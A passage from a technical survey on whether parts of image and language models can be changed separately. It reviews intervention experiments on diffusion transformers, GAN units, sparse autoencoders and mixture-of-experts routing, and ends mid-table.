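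*AttentionBender*, by Cole and Grierson (2026), is the most systematic work on a recent architecture. They altered Wan 2.1, a video diffusion transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 30 blocks of layers. Each block contains cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the video draws on each word of the prompt. Cole and Grierson scaled, shifted, rotated and flipped these maps, among other operations, and compared 4,560 videos generated from five prompts.

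Scaling the maps worked only in a narrow range. Enlarging those for a sailing ship by a factor of 1.04 produced a slightly larger ship, but larger factors soon deformed the picture. Shifting the maps moved the subject in the expected direction, though it often smeared or broke apart. Turning the maps upside down didn't turn the scene over. The sky generally stayed above the ground, and the horse in one video kept a recognisable eye and mane while its nose began to look like a hoof.

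The other layers seem to have moved the picture back towards familiar arrangements, since an inverted map should otherwise have given something closer to an inverted horse. Cole and Grierson suggest that cross-attention only sets roughly where things go, and that other parts of the network determine what they look like. They also found that altering only some of the blocks usually had much less effect than altering all 30, and that blocks 13 to 18 had the most influence.

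This resilience differs from the independence that Besserve and colleagues were looking for. In the eye generator, the second layer draws an eye wherever the first puts a dot, even where no dot appeared during training. Wan's layers, by contrast, partly override the change. They can do so because information about the scene also travels through self-attention, which relates regions of the video to one another, and through connections that bypass each block. A diffusion model also runs the same layers many times, so later steps can repair damage from earlier ones. Changes in the first three of Wan's ten denoising steps more often altered the layout, while changes in the last three usually left only minor artefacts. Altering a single layer at a single step may therefore have almost no visible effect, even if the layer matters a great deal.

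## Named units in image models: from GAN Dissection to diffusion transformers

Besserve and colleagues clustered a generator's channels and then named the clusters. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead started with a list of things people have words for, such as trees, doors and chairs, and searched for channels that match them. They call each channel a unit. Their generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

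### Matching units to objects

For each generated picture, a separate network marks the pixels that belong to trees, tables and so on. The experimenter enlarges a unit's grid to the size of the picture, keeps the area where its values exceed a threshold, and computes the intersection over union:

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of the areas

If a unit covers 40 pixels, a tree covers 50 and they share 30, the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. One example Bau and colleagues chose, a unit in a dining-room generator, reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables. If the unit and the table cover equal areas, only about half of the table lies inside the unit's area.

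Many units can share a label. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator 65 of 512 matched sofas. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a kitchen generator's window unit to predict whether a picture would contain a large window. The prediction was right 78.2 per cent of the time, but some pictures had large windows when the unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw windows too.

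### Removing and inserting objects

A match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues tested for causation by intervening on the units. They ablated units by setting them to zero, and inserted objects by setting units to the average value they have where the object is present. The average causal effect of a group of units is the amount of the object in the picture after insertion minus the amount after ablation. To find a group with a large effect, they gave every unit a coefficient from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully overwritten) and optimized the coefficients by gradient descent, with a penalty on high values. They kept the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

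In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were ablated. The same procedure only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are hard to remove because they define a conference room. They also found windows hard to remove from bedrooms, and note that building codes require bedrooms to have windows. A simpler explanation may be that dozens of units can draw chairs, so ablating 20 leaves plenty of others. In the dining-room generator, dozens of units match tables.

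The church generator gave a cleaner result. Ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures and left the buildings unchanged. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. This is the best evidence in either paper for a part that can change separately, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed the hidden walls. But later layers may instead fill any gap in a building with wall, so that the wall is computed only after the tree units are ablated.

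Bau and colleagues also ran an experiment with a random-unit control, which BEGAN's FID scores lacked. They looked through the pictures that activated each unit most and picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws. In pictures where these units were highly active, ablating them lowered the FID to real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. The improvement therefore depends on which units they ablated. The random ablation also shows that a GAN can lose 4 per cent of a layer's channels with no measurable harm.

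GAN Dissection takes its measure of causal effect from Judea Pearl and the statistician Paul Holland. Neither paper invokes the principle of independent mechanisms or tests whether a group of units can take each of its values in combination with every value of the other units.

### A door in the sky

The experiments with doors come closest to such a test. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in the fourth layer of the church generator, where each unit has an 8×8 grid of positions. They switched the units on at one position at a time, in 10,000 pictures. They always inserted the same values, but the doors differed in size, material and orientation to suit the building. Doors appeared easily on walls, and most easily where there was already a window. It was nearly impossible to produce one in trees or in the sky.

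Layers after the fourth cancel a door inserted in an unsuitable place. Bau and colleagues call this a veto, but they leave open how it works. When they followed the inserted change through the network, it grew from layer to layer up to the twelfth, and its effect on the last hidden layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

The door units could still be an independent mechanism even though their effect depends on context. The first reading of the principle doesn't require a mechanism to have the same effect whatever the others are doing. For example, a light switch does nothing during a power cut, but the switch and the power supply are still separate mechanisms, and an electrician can replace either one.

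The definition of a module is stricter, because it requires every value of the door units to be compatible with every surrounding. Bau and colleagues chose these units because they are active where there are doors, so strong door values in the sky are probably an off-support state. If so, the units are not a module, even though the resulting picture shows an ordinary church under an empty sky. Clipping hid the impossible hybrids of the diagonal band in a similar way. Recording the door units' values in the sky across many unaltered pictures would test this. If the values are sometimes high there without a door appearing, the combination is possible and the veto is part of normal operation.

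The generator's suppression of out-of-place objects is a disadvantage either way for a user who wants an elephant in a china shop, since it blocks even much less unusual combinations. The door units are better described as controlling whether a building has a door at a certain place, a property the sky can't have.

### Steps and positions in a diffusion transformer

Most of the strongest image generators are now diffusion transformers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarize how they work in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*. During training, an encoder compresses each picture into a small grid, and the training program adds random noise to the grid. The transformer learns to estimate what to remove, given the noisy grid *z*, the noise level *t* and a text prompt *c*. To generate a picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise, runs the transformer, removes part of the estimated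 noise, and repeats the process with the same transformer on the slightly cleaner grid. After the last step, a decoder turns the grid into a picture.

Inside the transformer, each patch of the grid has its own list of channel values, the hidden state. A stack of blocks updates this list one after another:

new state = old state + *α* × block(old state, *t*, *c*)

The scaling factor *α* has a separate value for each channel and depends on the noise level and the prompt. Each block adds its output to the existing values, so if an experimenter erases a value in one block, the next block may add it back.

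In a GAN, naming a layer and a channel is enough to specify a swap. In a diffusion transformer, the same channel occurs at every patch, after every block and in every denoising step. FLUX.1[schnell], a distilled model that needs only four steps, has 57 blocks and divides a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 patches. A single channel therefore takes 57 × 4 × 1,024 values, or about 233,000, per image, and a researcher has to specify which of them to swap.

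Whether an intervention works can depend on the sampling step at which it is applied. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) suppressed a group of cat features in FLUX.1[schnell] on prompts for a cat. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it in 36 attempts.

### Tracing features through FLUX.1

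Individual channels in a transformer usually help represent many concepts, so Mazur and colleagues intervened on features, which they found with transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP, the small network in each block that processes each position separately. It learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input using 49,152 features, only a few of which are active at any position. Each feature adds a fixed pattern to the output, in proportion to its activity. With separate transcoders for the picture and the text, experimenters can look for a feature that is active on red areas or on the word "dog".

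An attribution graph shows which earlier features made a chosen feature active. Mazur and colleagues run the model once on a prompt and then freeze its non-linear parts, including the attention weights, so that the input to the chosen feature is a sum of contributions. In an invented example, the feature for red areas receives +5 from text features on the words "stop sign" and −2 from those on "white". The total is +3, so the sign comes out red although the prompt asked for a white one. Given this graph, one could try suppressing the stop-sign contributions as well as the red feature itself.

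The experiment used eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, with 30 random starts each. Every set in the table below contains the red feature, and the sets in the last four rows also contain three text features chosen by different rules. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Still red (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
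|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three that stand out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active together with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The last column matters most for modules because it measures damage to something the intervention was supposed to leave alone. Intervening on the graph's features destroyed the object in 33 of 240 pictures (13.8 per cent). These included all 30 pictures for one prompt, a blue strawberry, but only three of the 210 pictures for the other seven prompts. Colour therefore seems to be separable from the object in most of these cases but not for the strawberry, which Mazur and colleagues suggest is recognisable partly because it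 is red. It is less certain that the graph's features are better than features that are often active together with the red one. The two sets didn't differ significantly in producing the right colour, and when a vision-language model judged the same pictures, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points.

Suppression was also fairly selective for reflections in water. Suppressing a feature in block 11 weakened or removed the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and the water surface stayed intact in 38 of those 44. Suppressing a similar feature in block 12 left the surface intact in only 18 of 48. Suppressing two minor features from block 11 changed none of the 85 pictures, so suppression alone doesn't explain the effect. Again a single annotator labelled the pictures, and the vision-language model counted only 16 successful removals for block 11, compared with the annotator's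 44.

In other cases the features were entangled. Suppressing the dog features on prompts for a dog removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in its place only once. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Inverting this feature as well turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures, but they also changed the strength of the suppression, so the increase can't be attributed to the inversion alone. The graph had revealed a real causal link, but that link means the dog and cat features are not separate.

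A feature can also have the right label but almost no effect. On prompts for a room without a cat, text features for emptiness were correctly active, but the model usually drew a cat. Amplifying these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent, whereas suppressing the cat features removed the cat every time.

Mazur and colleagues intervene by multiplying a feature's activity by a constant, which was −80 in the colour experiment, although a transcoder feature is never negative in normal operation. The altered states are therefore off-support by construction, and success depends on whether the rest of the network can still process them. To move a red object to the right, they suppressed the feature for "left" and amplified the one for "right". This worked in 85 per cent of pictures at a strength of 10, but at 30 it degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition.

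The graphs also leave out most of the model. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, which process picture and text with separate weights, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which process them together. The case studies use transcoders for the first 16 blocks only, so the graphs don't cover the last 41. The effect of every intervention passes through those 41 blocks before it appears in the picture. Even in the modelled part, features account for only 46 per cent of the input to a typical picture feature, and much of the rest is error. Researchers can use the graphs to choose what to change, but the evidence that something changes separately comes from the finished pictures.

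Mazur and colleagues present their graphs as candidate pathways and do not invoke the principle of independent mechanisms. Their labels also cover only the outcomes they asked annotators about. For example, an annotator who checks whether the stop sign is white and still a stop sign doesn't record whether the road behind it has changed.

### The dominant channels

A few channels in diffusion transformers have values far larger than all the others. In Stable Diffusion 3, channel 810 of 1,536 is unusually large at every patch. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found that its average magnitude stays near 150 whatever the prompt and grows during denoising. When they set the dominant channels to zero in a single block, the images kept their layout and content but lost fine detail such as hair and eyes. Zeroing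 the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels had almost no effect.

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (May 2026) concluded instead that the channels with the largest average values carry the meaning of the picture. They zeroed these channels in every block and at every step in five models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Image quality collapsed and the pictures matched their prompts much less well, while zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest averages did little harm. Interventions on the image channels caused more unnatural artefacts than interventions on the text channels. The work extends a test from *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, in which Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could remove up to two thirds of the numbers that encode a model's conditioning input, such as a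 class label, without much loss of quality.

The two findings may both be correct for their own interventions, which differ in scope. After a channel is deleted in one block, later blocks can write to it again unless it is deleted there too. In their later paper, from July 2026, Gan and colleagues still hold that the dominant channels contribute detail and not meaning.

Neither intervention shows that these channels are a separate part. Transformers normalise the hidden state before each block uses it, dividing all channels by their overall spread. Suppose one channel has the value 150 and the other 1,535 have magnitudes of about 1. The spread is then about 4, but it falls to about 1 if the large channel is zeroed, which makes all the other channels roughly four times larger after normalisation. The damage may therefore come from rescaling the other channels. A control that zeroes small channels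 can't detect this, because they hardly affect the spread.

The damage from zeroing a dominant channel measures how much the network relies on it, which is a different property from whether it is a separate module. If a dominant channel had exactly the same value in every picture, it would be a module under the formal definition, because its only possible value is compatible with everything else. Swapping it between two pictures would change nothing, but zeroing it could still ruin both. Real dominant channels vary from patch to patch, but the same distinction applies to them.

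Turri and colleagues also made swaps, which are closer to the method used on the face generators. They generated a source picture and a target picture from the same noise but different prompts. In the middle blocks, they copied the source's 1,024 most dominant channels into the target, but only within the outline of the source's main subject, found by clustering the channel values. This can place the source's subject in the target's scene. The swap involves more than a "few" channels, since 1,024 is a third of the channels in FLUX.1.

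Without the outline, the swap changed the entire picture. On FLUX.1[dev], the result scored 99.9 for similarity to the source and 4.3 for similarity to the target, on a scale where identical pictures score 100. The unswapped channels did not preserve the target's background or anything else, probably because the later blocks recomputed them from the altered state. With the outline, the result scored 61.4 for the source and 31.3 for the target.

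In an appendix ablation, Turri and colleagues tested how much the choice of channels matters. They copied either 1,024 random channels, the 1,024 smallest or the 1,024 most dominant, using the same kind of outline each time. The score in the table is high only if the result resembles both originals.

| Model | Random channels | Smallest channels | Dominant channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 14.8 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
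| FLUX.1[dev] | 18.5 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

In four of the five models, the smallest channels worked about as well as the dominant ones. The result in those models depends mostly on the outline, so the swaps mainly separate one region of the picture from another. Only in Qwen-Image did the result depend strongly on copying the dominant channels. Turri and colleagues never mention the principle of independent mechanisms, and they acknowledge that their outlines don't distinguish between objects or parts within the subject. If the subject is a rider on a horse, the swap moves both.

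## Training a model so that its parts can be changed separately

The experiments so far searched for separate parts in generators that nobody had trained to have them. Researchers can also change the training to encourage such parts, as the spectral penalty on the face VAE did in a mild way by discouraging two layers from becoming specially fitted to each other. Two later projects took a pretrained model and retrained it around parts the researchers had chosen, first in images and then in language.

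### Shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, started from BigGAN-deep-256, the model in which Besserve and colleagues had swapped channels. They made three copies and trained one to produce an object's shape, one its texture and one the background. A fixed formula combines the three outputs at every pixel:

image = *m* × *f* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

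The shape network produces the mask *m*, which is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The texture *f* and the background *b* each fill the whole frame, and the mask determines which is visible.

Each network receives random numbers and a class label. During training, all three get the same numbers and label as an unaltered BigGAN, and their combined image has to resemble BigGAN's. Sauer and Geiger also gave each network its own loss, because otherwise the texture network could draw the entire picture while the mask was all ones. The shape network has to produce a mask that is nearly black and white and covers between 10 and 90 per cent of the frame. For the texture network, the training program cuts 36 small patches from the object, arranges them in a six-by-six grid and rewards textures that resemble the grid, which doesn't show the object's outline. The background network has to produce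 pictures in which U2-Net, a separate network that outlines the most noticeable object in a photograph, finds nothing to outline.

After training, a user can give each of the three networks a different label, such as mushroom for the shape, barrel for the texture and grey whale for the background. With a thousand classes, this allows a billion combinations. The networks also draw their random numbers separately, so the mask, the texture and the background share no latent ancestors and are exact modules by construction. The face GANs and BigGAN almost certainly had no exact modules.

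Sauer and Geiger's own control shows that exact modules can still be useless. They switched off one loss at a time and recorded the average mask value and the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover many classes.

| Training | Inception score | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Without the texture loss | 198.4 | 0.9 |
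| Without the background loss | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Without the shape loss | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| Without the comparison to BigGAN | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| Unaltered BigGAN | 202.9 | |

The two altered versions with the best image-quality scores failed to separate anything. Without the texture loss, the mask covers 90 per cent of the picture and the texture network produces nearly all of it, so a new background changes almost nothing, even though the modules are as exact as before. Image quality was already weak evidence for modules in the face GANs, and here it is misleading.

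Even when the model is trained with all the losses, some content ends up in the wrong part. The texture for a small bird high in the sky still contains a lot of sky, and some backgrounds keep a trace of the object, such as a dog's snout.

Sauer and Geiger used the recombined images to train classifiers. The clearest result comes from handwritten digits whose colour and background colour both indicated the right answer in training but were random in the test. A classifier with ordinary training got 10.3 per cent right, about chance. Adding recombined images raised this to 89.0 per cent, while adding images from an ordinary GAN raised it only to 10.8 per cent, so the benefit came from the recombination rather than from having more images.

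The effect was smaller on ImageNet. A classifier's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the object's own class, and training on recombined images reduced this gap to 3.3 points. But only 1.2 points of the reduction came from better accuracy on random backgrounds, with the other 2.8 due to worse accuracy on matching ones.

Sauer and Geiger describe the training as free of direct supervision, meaning that nobody labelled shapes, textures or backgrounds. But it used a lot of other supervision: class labels, BigGAN's images as targets, and U2-Net, which was trained on about 10,500 images. Most importantly, they assumed from the start that a picture consists of one object in front of a background. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for many medical images.

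The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) criticises the method as computationally demanding and hard to generalise. The second criticism seems fairer than the first. Training took 12 hours on a single graphics card, because most of the computation had already gone into training BigGAN. But the method is harder to extend to text, because there is no formula for composing a sentence out of parts as obvious as the one for images.

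### Sparse autoencoders

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) applied the principle of independent mechanisms to the features of language models. Its main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose hidden state is a list of 2,304 numbers. Many researchers believe that such models represent each concept as a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a model can represent more concepts than this space has dimensions because only a few concepts matter at any one word. This is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap.

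A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It resembles a transcoder, but it rebuilds the hidden state itself instead of predicting an MLP's output. For a hidden state *x*, the version that Miller and colleagues use computes

*z* = TopK(*E* × *x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *D* × *z* + *b*₂

The encoder *E* gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder *D* is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's score and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until this sum is close to *x*. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features with *K* = 20, so 20 active features have to reproduce all 2,304 numbers in *x*.

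Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but the feature may not be a fixed unit of the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of separately trained SAEs and found that only some had close counterparts.

### When features overlap

Suppose the feature *f*₁ = (1, 0) stands for Mike and *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) stands for Paul, both of length 1. An experimenter reads how active a feature is by taking the inner product of the hidden state and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The inner product of *f*₁ and *f*₂ is 0.6, so pushing the state by δ along *f*₁ raises the reading for Mike by δ and the reading for Paul by 0.6δ. Miller and colleagues call this side effect interference. If the inner product were 0.1, the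 reading for Paul would rise by only 0.1δ.

The SAE's training loss includes a penalty meant to reduce interference. The penalty is the sum of the squared inner products between pairs of features, multiplied by a strength λ. A pair with an inner product of 0.6 therefore adds 36 times as much to the loss as a pair with an inner product of 0.1.

The penalty can't reach zero, because at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to one another in 2,304 dimensions. The 65,536 features can be almost orthogonal, but the Welch bound implies that their typical inner product (root mean square) must be at least about 0.02.

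Theorem 4.1 of the paper connects these overlaps to the model's output. Let *Z* be the list of true feature strengths, so that the hidden state is *D* × *Z*. Reading every feature along its own direction gives *G* × *Z*, where *G* contains all the inner products and has ones on its diagonal. An ideal model would compute its output from *A* × *Z* for some matrix *A*, but the actual model computes it from *A* × *G* × *Z*. If an experimenter pushes feature *j* by δ, the error in the readings is

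(*G* − *I*) × (*Z* + δ*e*ⱼ)

Here *I* is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged, and *e*ⱼ has a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere. Part of the error was there before the push. The new part has a squared size of δ² times the sum of feature *j*'s squared inner products with all the others. Multiplying by *A* enlarges an error at most by a factor ‖*A*‖, and converting the result into probabilities at least halves it. Averaged over all *d* features, this gives

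mean squared mismatch ≤ ½‖*A*‖² × mean ‖(*G* − *I*)*Z*‖² + ½‖*A*‖² × δ² × (*d* − 1) × μ

where μ is the average squared inner product between different features. With only two features, (*d* − 1) × μ is 0.36 at an inner product of 0.6 and 0.01 at 0.1.

The many small overlaps between 65,536 features add up: by the Welch bound, (*d* − 1) × μ is at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27, even for the best possible set of directions. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 2, so a limit above 2 rules nothing out. For a push of 200, the size used in the main experiment, the limit falls below 2 only if ‖*A*‖ is less than about 1/500. The theorem gives a reason to try the penalty but doesn't predict how well it will work.

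It also assumes that the model reads each feature along that feature's own direction, but the model doesn't have to. The two features at 0.6 can be read with the directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) instead. A push along *f*₁ then changes only the first reading, and a push along *f*₂ only the second. No choice of reading directions can do this exactly for 65,536 features at once, but SAEs seem to do it approximately. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) found that in autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, another small language model, features often active together could have overlapping decoder directions while the encoder still read them with little interference.

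Costa and Tolooshams also object to measuring interference by inner products alone, because two overlapping features don't disturb each other if they are never active at the same time. Their measure multiplies the inner product by how often both features are active and by how strongly. During training, the overlap across all pairs rose, while the interference measured this way fell from its peak. Much of a penalty on all pairs falls on features that are never active together in ordinary text. Such features can still interfere during an intervention, because an experimenter can activate them together.

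### Swapping names in Gemma 2

Miller and colleagues took a pretrained SAE and trained it further on MetaMathQA, a collection of maths word problems with worked solutions. They used penalty strengths of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they penalised a random 1,024 features at each step. They then froze the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction. All information has to pass through the SAE, so none can bypass a swap, whereas skip connections in BEGAN and BigGAN allowed this.

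Inserting an SAE normally makes a language model worse because the SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites a case in which GPT-4 with an SAE predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. To reduce this loss, Chen, Engels and Tegmark adapt the language model to the SAE. They keep the model's original weights fixed and add a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and they train only these. This closed 30 to 55 per cent of the gap in performance between the model with the SAE and the model without it.

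Miller and colleagues adapted Gemma in a similar way. Chen and colleagues trained the corrections to reproduce the original model's predictions, but Miller and colleagues trained theirs on the maths solutions and let the SAE's encoder change too. This produced a new network that solves maths problems through almost orthogonal features, so experiments on it aren't evidence about the original Gemma or about whether ordinary language models already contain modules.

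Without the penalty (λ = 0), the features did not become almost orthogonal, and their overlap fell with each increase in λ. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) had found the same in another SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. Its penalty reduced the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour to less than half that in an ordinary SAE. One cause of the overlap is that SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, which favours merging "red" and "square" into one feature for red squares. If the original two are at right angles, a merged direction halfway between them has an inner product of 0.71 with each.

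For the main test, Miller and colleagues identified 12 features for male first names and chose 30 problems about men from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. In each run, they switched off the feature for the name in the problem wherever it was active and set the feature for another name to 200. Using 12 original names, 11 replacements for each and 30 problems gave 3,960 examples.

The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the solutions at the strictest penalty and in 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases. Between 60 and 66 per cent of the answers were correct at every penalty and push tested, and the penalty had no significant effect on this share at the chosen push of 200.

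In another example, they replaced Mike with a feature for aquariums. The solution began with "Aquaman" writing letters to his friends and still reached the right total of 624 pages. The later layers apparently adapted the aquarium feature to fit where a man's name belongs, much as the inserted doors in *GAN Dissection* adapted to their buildings.

If the new name appears in the text, the intervention worked. To check whether it also left everything else unchanged, Miller and colleagues compared each solution with the one the model wrote without the swap. The first measure in the table is the share of the original text that remains in the same order, and higher is better. The second is how much the mix of active features changed, and lower is better.

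| Penalty strength | Text preserved | Change in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The model trained with the strictest penalty scored slightly better than the one trained with none, but the two with milder penalties scored worse on both measures, even though the penalties had reduced the overlaps. If less overlap meant less interference, the scores should have improved with each stricter penalty. Miller and colleagues trained only one model per penalty, and their error bars reflect only the choice of examples, so two training runs with the same penalty might differ by as much as these rows do.

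The gain in correct names is more convincing, because it grew with each increase in the penalty. It also grew in a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, where stricter penalties also removed the old name more reliably. But part of the gain may instead come from the SAE using fewer features, which leaves fewer that can interfere. At the strictest penalty, Gemma's SAE used only about two thirds as many features as it did with no penalty.

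Swaps of other concepts gave mixed results. For five animals, the new animal appeared in 93.4 per cent of solutions with the strictest penalty and 90.6 per cent without a penalty. Accuracy was also higher with the penalty, at 72.5 per cent against 62.8 per cent. The accuracy gap was widest at the weakest push (78.4 per cent against 60.0 per cent), where interference should matter least, so the penalised model may simply have been better at these problems.

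For five locations, the new word appeared slightly less often with the strictest penalty, in 56.4 per cent of solutions against 60.0. Miller and colleagues point out that a solution often doesn't need to repeat where the story takes place. This explains why both numbers are low, but not why the penalty didn't help.

The stable accuracy on the name problems is also weak evidence of isolation. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name doesn't affect the answer, since Mike and Paul write the same number of pages. The names were all male, so no swap required the pronouns to change. A stricter test would replace the feature for "twice" with one for "three times" and check whether the answer changes to the new correct value.

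The printed answer key has errors too. It gives 350 for a problem whose answer is 2 gallons of root beer, and 27 for one whose answer is a wait of 145 minutes. If the scoring used this key, no model could score above 28 out of 30. The errors would affect all four penalties alike, so the penalties can still be compared.

### Editing a causal model that has no effect

Swapping names did change the text, but *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (Xun, 2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which training produced the intended structure and changing that structure had almost no effect. Xun trained small transformers, with 22.6 million and 125 million parameters, on artificial worlds. Each world is a small structural causal model, so the right answer to any question about an intervention is known exactly.

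The transformers contain a library of slots, 600 in the larger model. Each slot stores a piece of causal structure, such as which variable affects which and whether the effect is positive or negative. Each slot also belongs to one type of evidence, and an additional loss trained the model to send evidence to slots of the right type. The rest of the network receives its information through the library, so the stored structure could influence the answers.

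The training succeeded by most measures. Evidence went to the right type of slot far more often than chance, and more consistently than in control models trained without type labels. The library also barely reduced general performance, raising the loss by at most 0.0082 nats over an ordinary transformer of the same size.

Xun then flipped the signs of stored causal links in the larger model, which should have turned positive effects into negative ones. In 150 edits on each of three trained models, the numerical answer never changed by more than 0.0000034. The answers therefore came from outside the library, although it had learned where to send evidence.

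The edits also had exactly zero effect on unrelated answers, but they didn't affect the related ones either, and a component that does nothing passes any test for side effects. When Sauer and Geiger trained without the texture loss, the mask hid most of the background network's output, so that network did almost nothing.

Adjusting the numerical parameters in a slot worked better than flipping signs, but only for the case used in the adjustment. In the smaller model, such edits scored 0.855 on that case and 0.124 on variants of it. The larger model scored 0.217 on variants, below the pass mark of 0.30 that Xun had set before the experiment. Xun suggests that gradient descent may produce models that use discrete slots as addresses and do the calculation in ordinary weights, but the experiments don't test this explanation. They also cover only one architecture and artificial worlds, so other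 designs might connect the stored structure to the answers better.

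## Language models: testing experts, neurons and weights for separate functions

Language models are very unlikely to satisfy the Cartesian-product definition of a module, since half of a hidden state is probably enough to identify the whole prompt. Most researchers who look for separate parts in them test for selectivity instead. A component is selective if removing it damages one function much more than the others. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria applied this criterion in June 2026 to Command A+, a large open model from Cohere. They pre-registered the test, fixing the candidate modules and the pass mark before they removed anything.

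### Six families of experts

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has one MLP that processes every token (a word or part of a word). Command A+ is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted according to their scores. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as the new standard for large language models. Command A+ has 128 experts, eight of which run on any one token, plus a shared expert that runs on every token, so only 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters are active for each token (Cohere Labs, *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* model card, 2026).

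With this design, some experts might specialise in mathematics and others in Arabic. To find candidates, Salomone and colleagues ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much the router used each expert. For each of six kinds of text, they chose a family of the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how strongly the router selected an expert for that kind of text in particular. Three families were for abilities (mathematics, code and general reasoning) and three for languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish).

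They removed a family by setting its router scores to minus infinity, so that its experts never ran. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and two run. With Cohere's formula, the first two get weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. If an experimenter masks the first expert, the second and third run instead, with weights of about 0.59 and 0.41. Masking works the same way in Command A+, where eight experts still run but some of them replace masked ones.

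The main measure of damage is the rise in negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*) over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.69 nats means that the typical probability has halved. A family had to meet two conditions to count as a module:

1. Masking it damages its own kind of text more than masking 16 random experts does. The threshold is the mean of about ten random draws plus two standard deviations.
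2. The largest side effect on another kind of text is at most one third of the damage to its own.

The looser version of the rule uses the measured values directly. The strict version allows for sampling error by using the low end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the intended damage and the high end for the side effect. For languages, the results in the table come from Wikipedia articles that were not used to choose the families. The ratios are calculated from the rounded values.

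| Family | Damage to own text | Random threshold | Worst side effect | Ratio | Looser rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | pass | pass |
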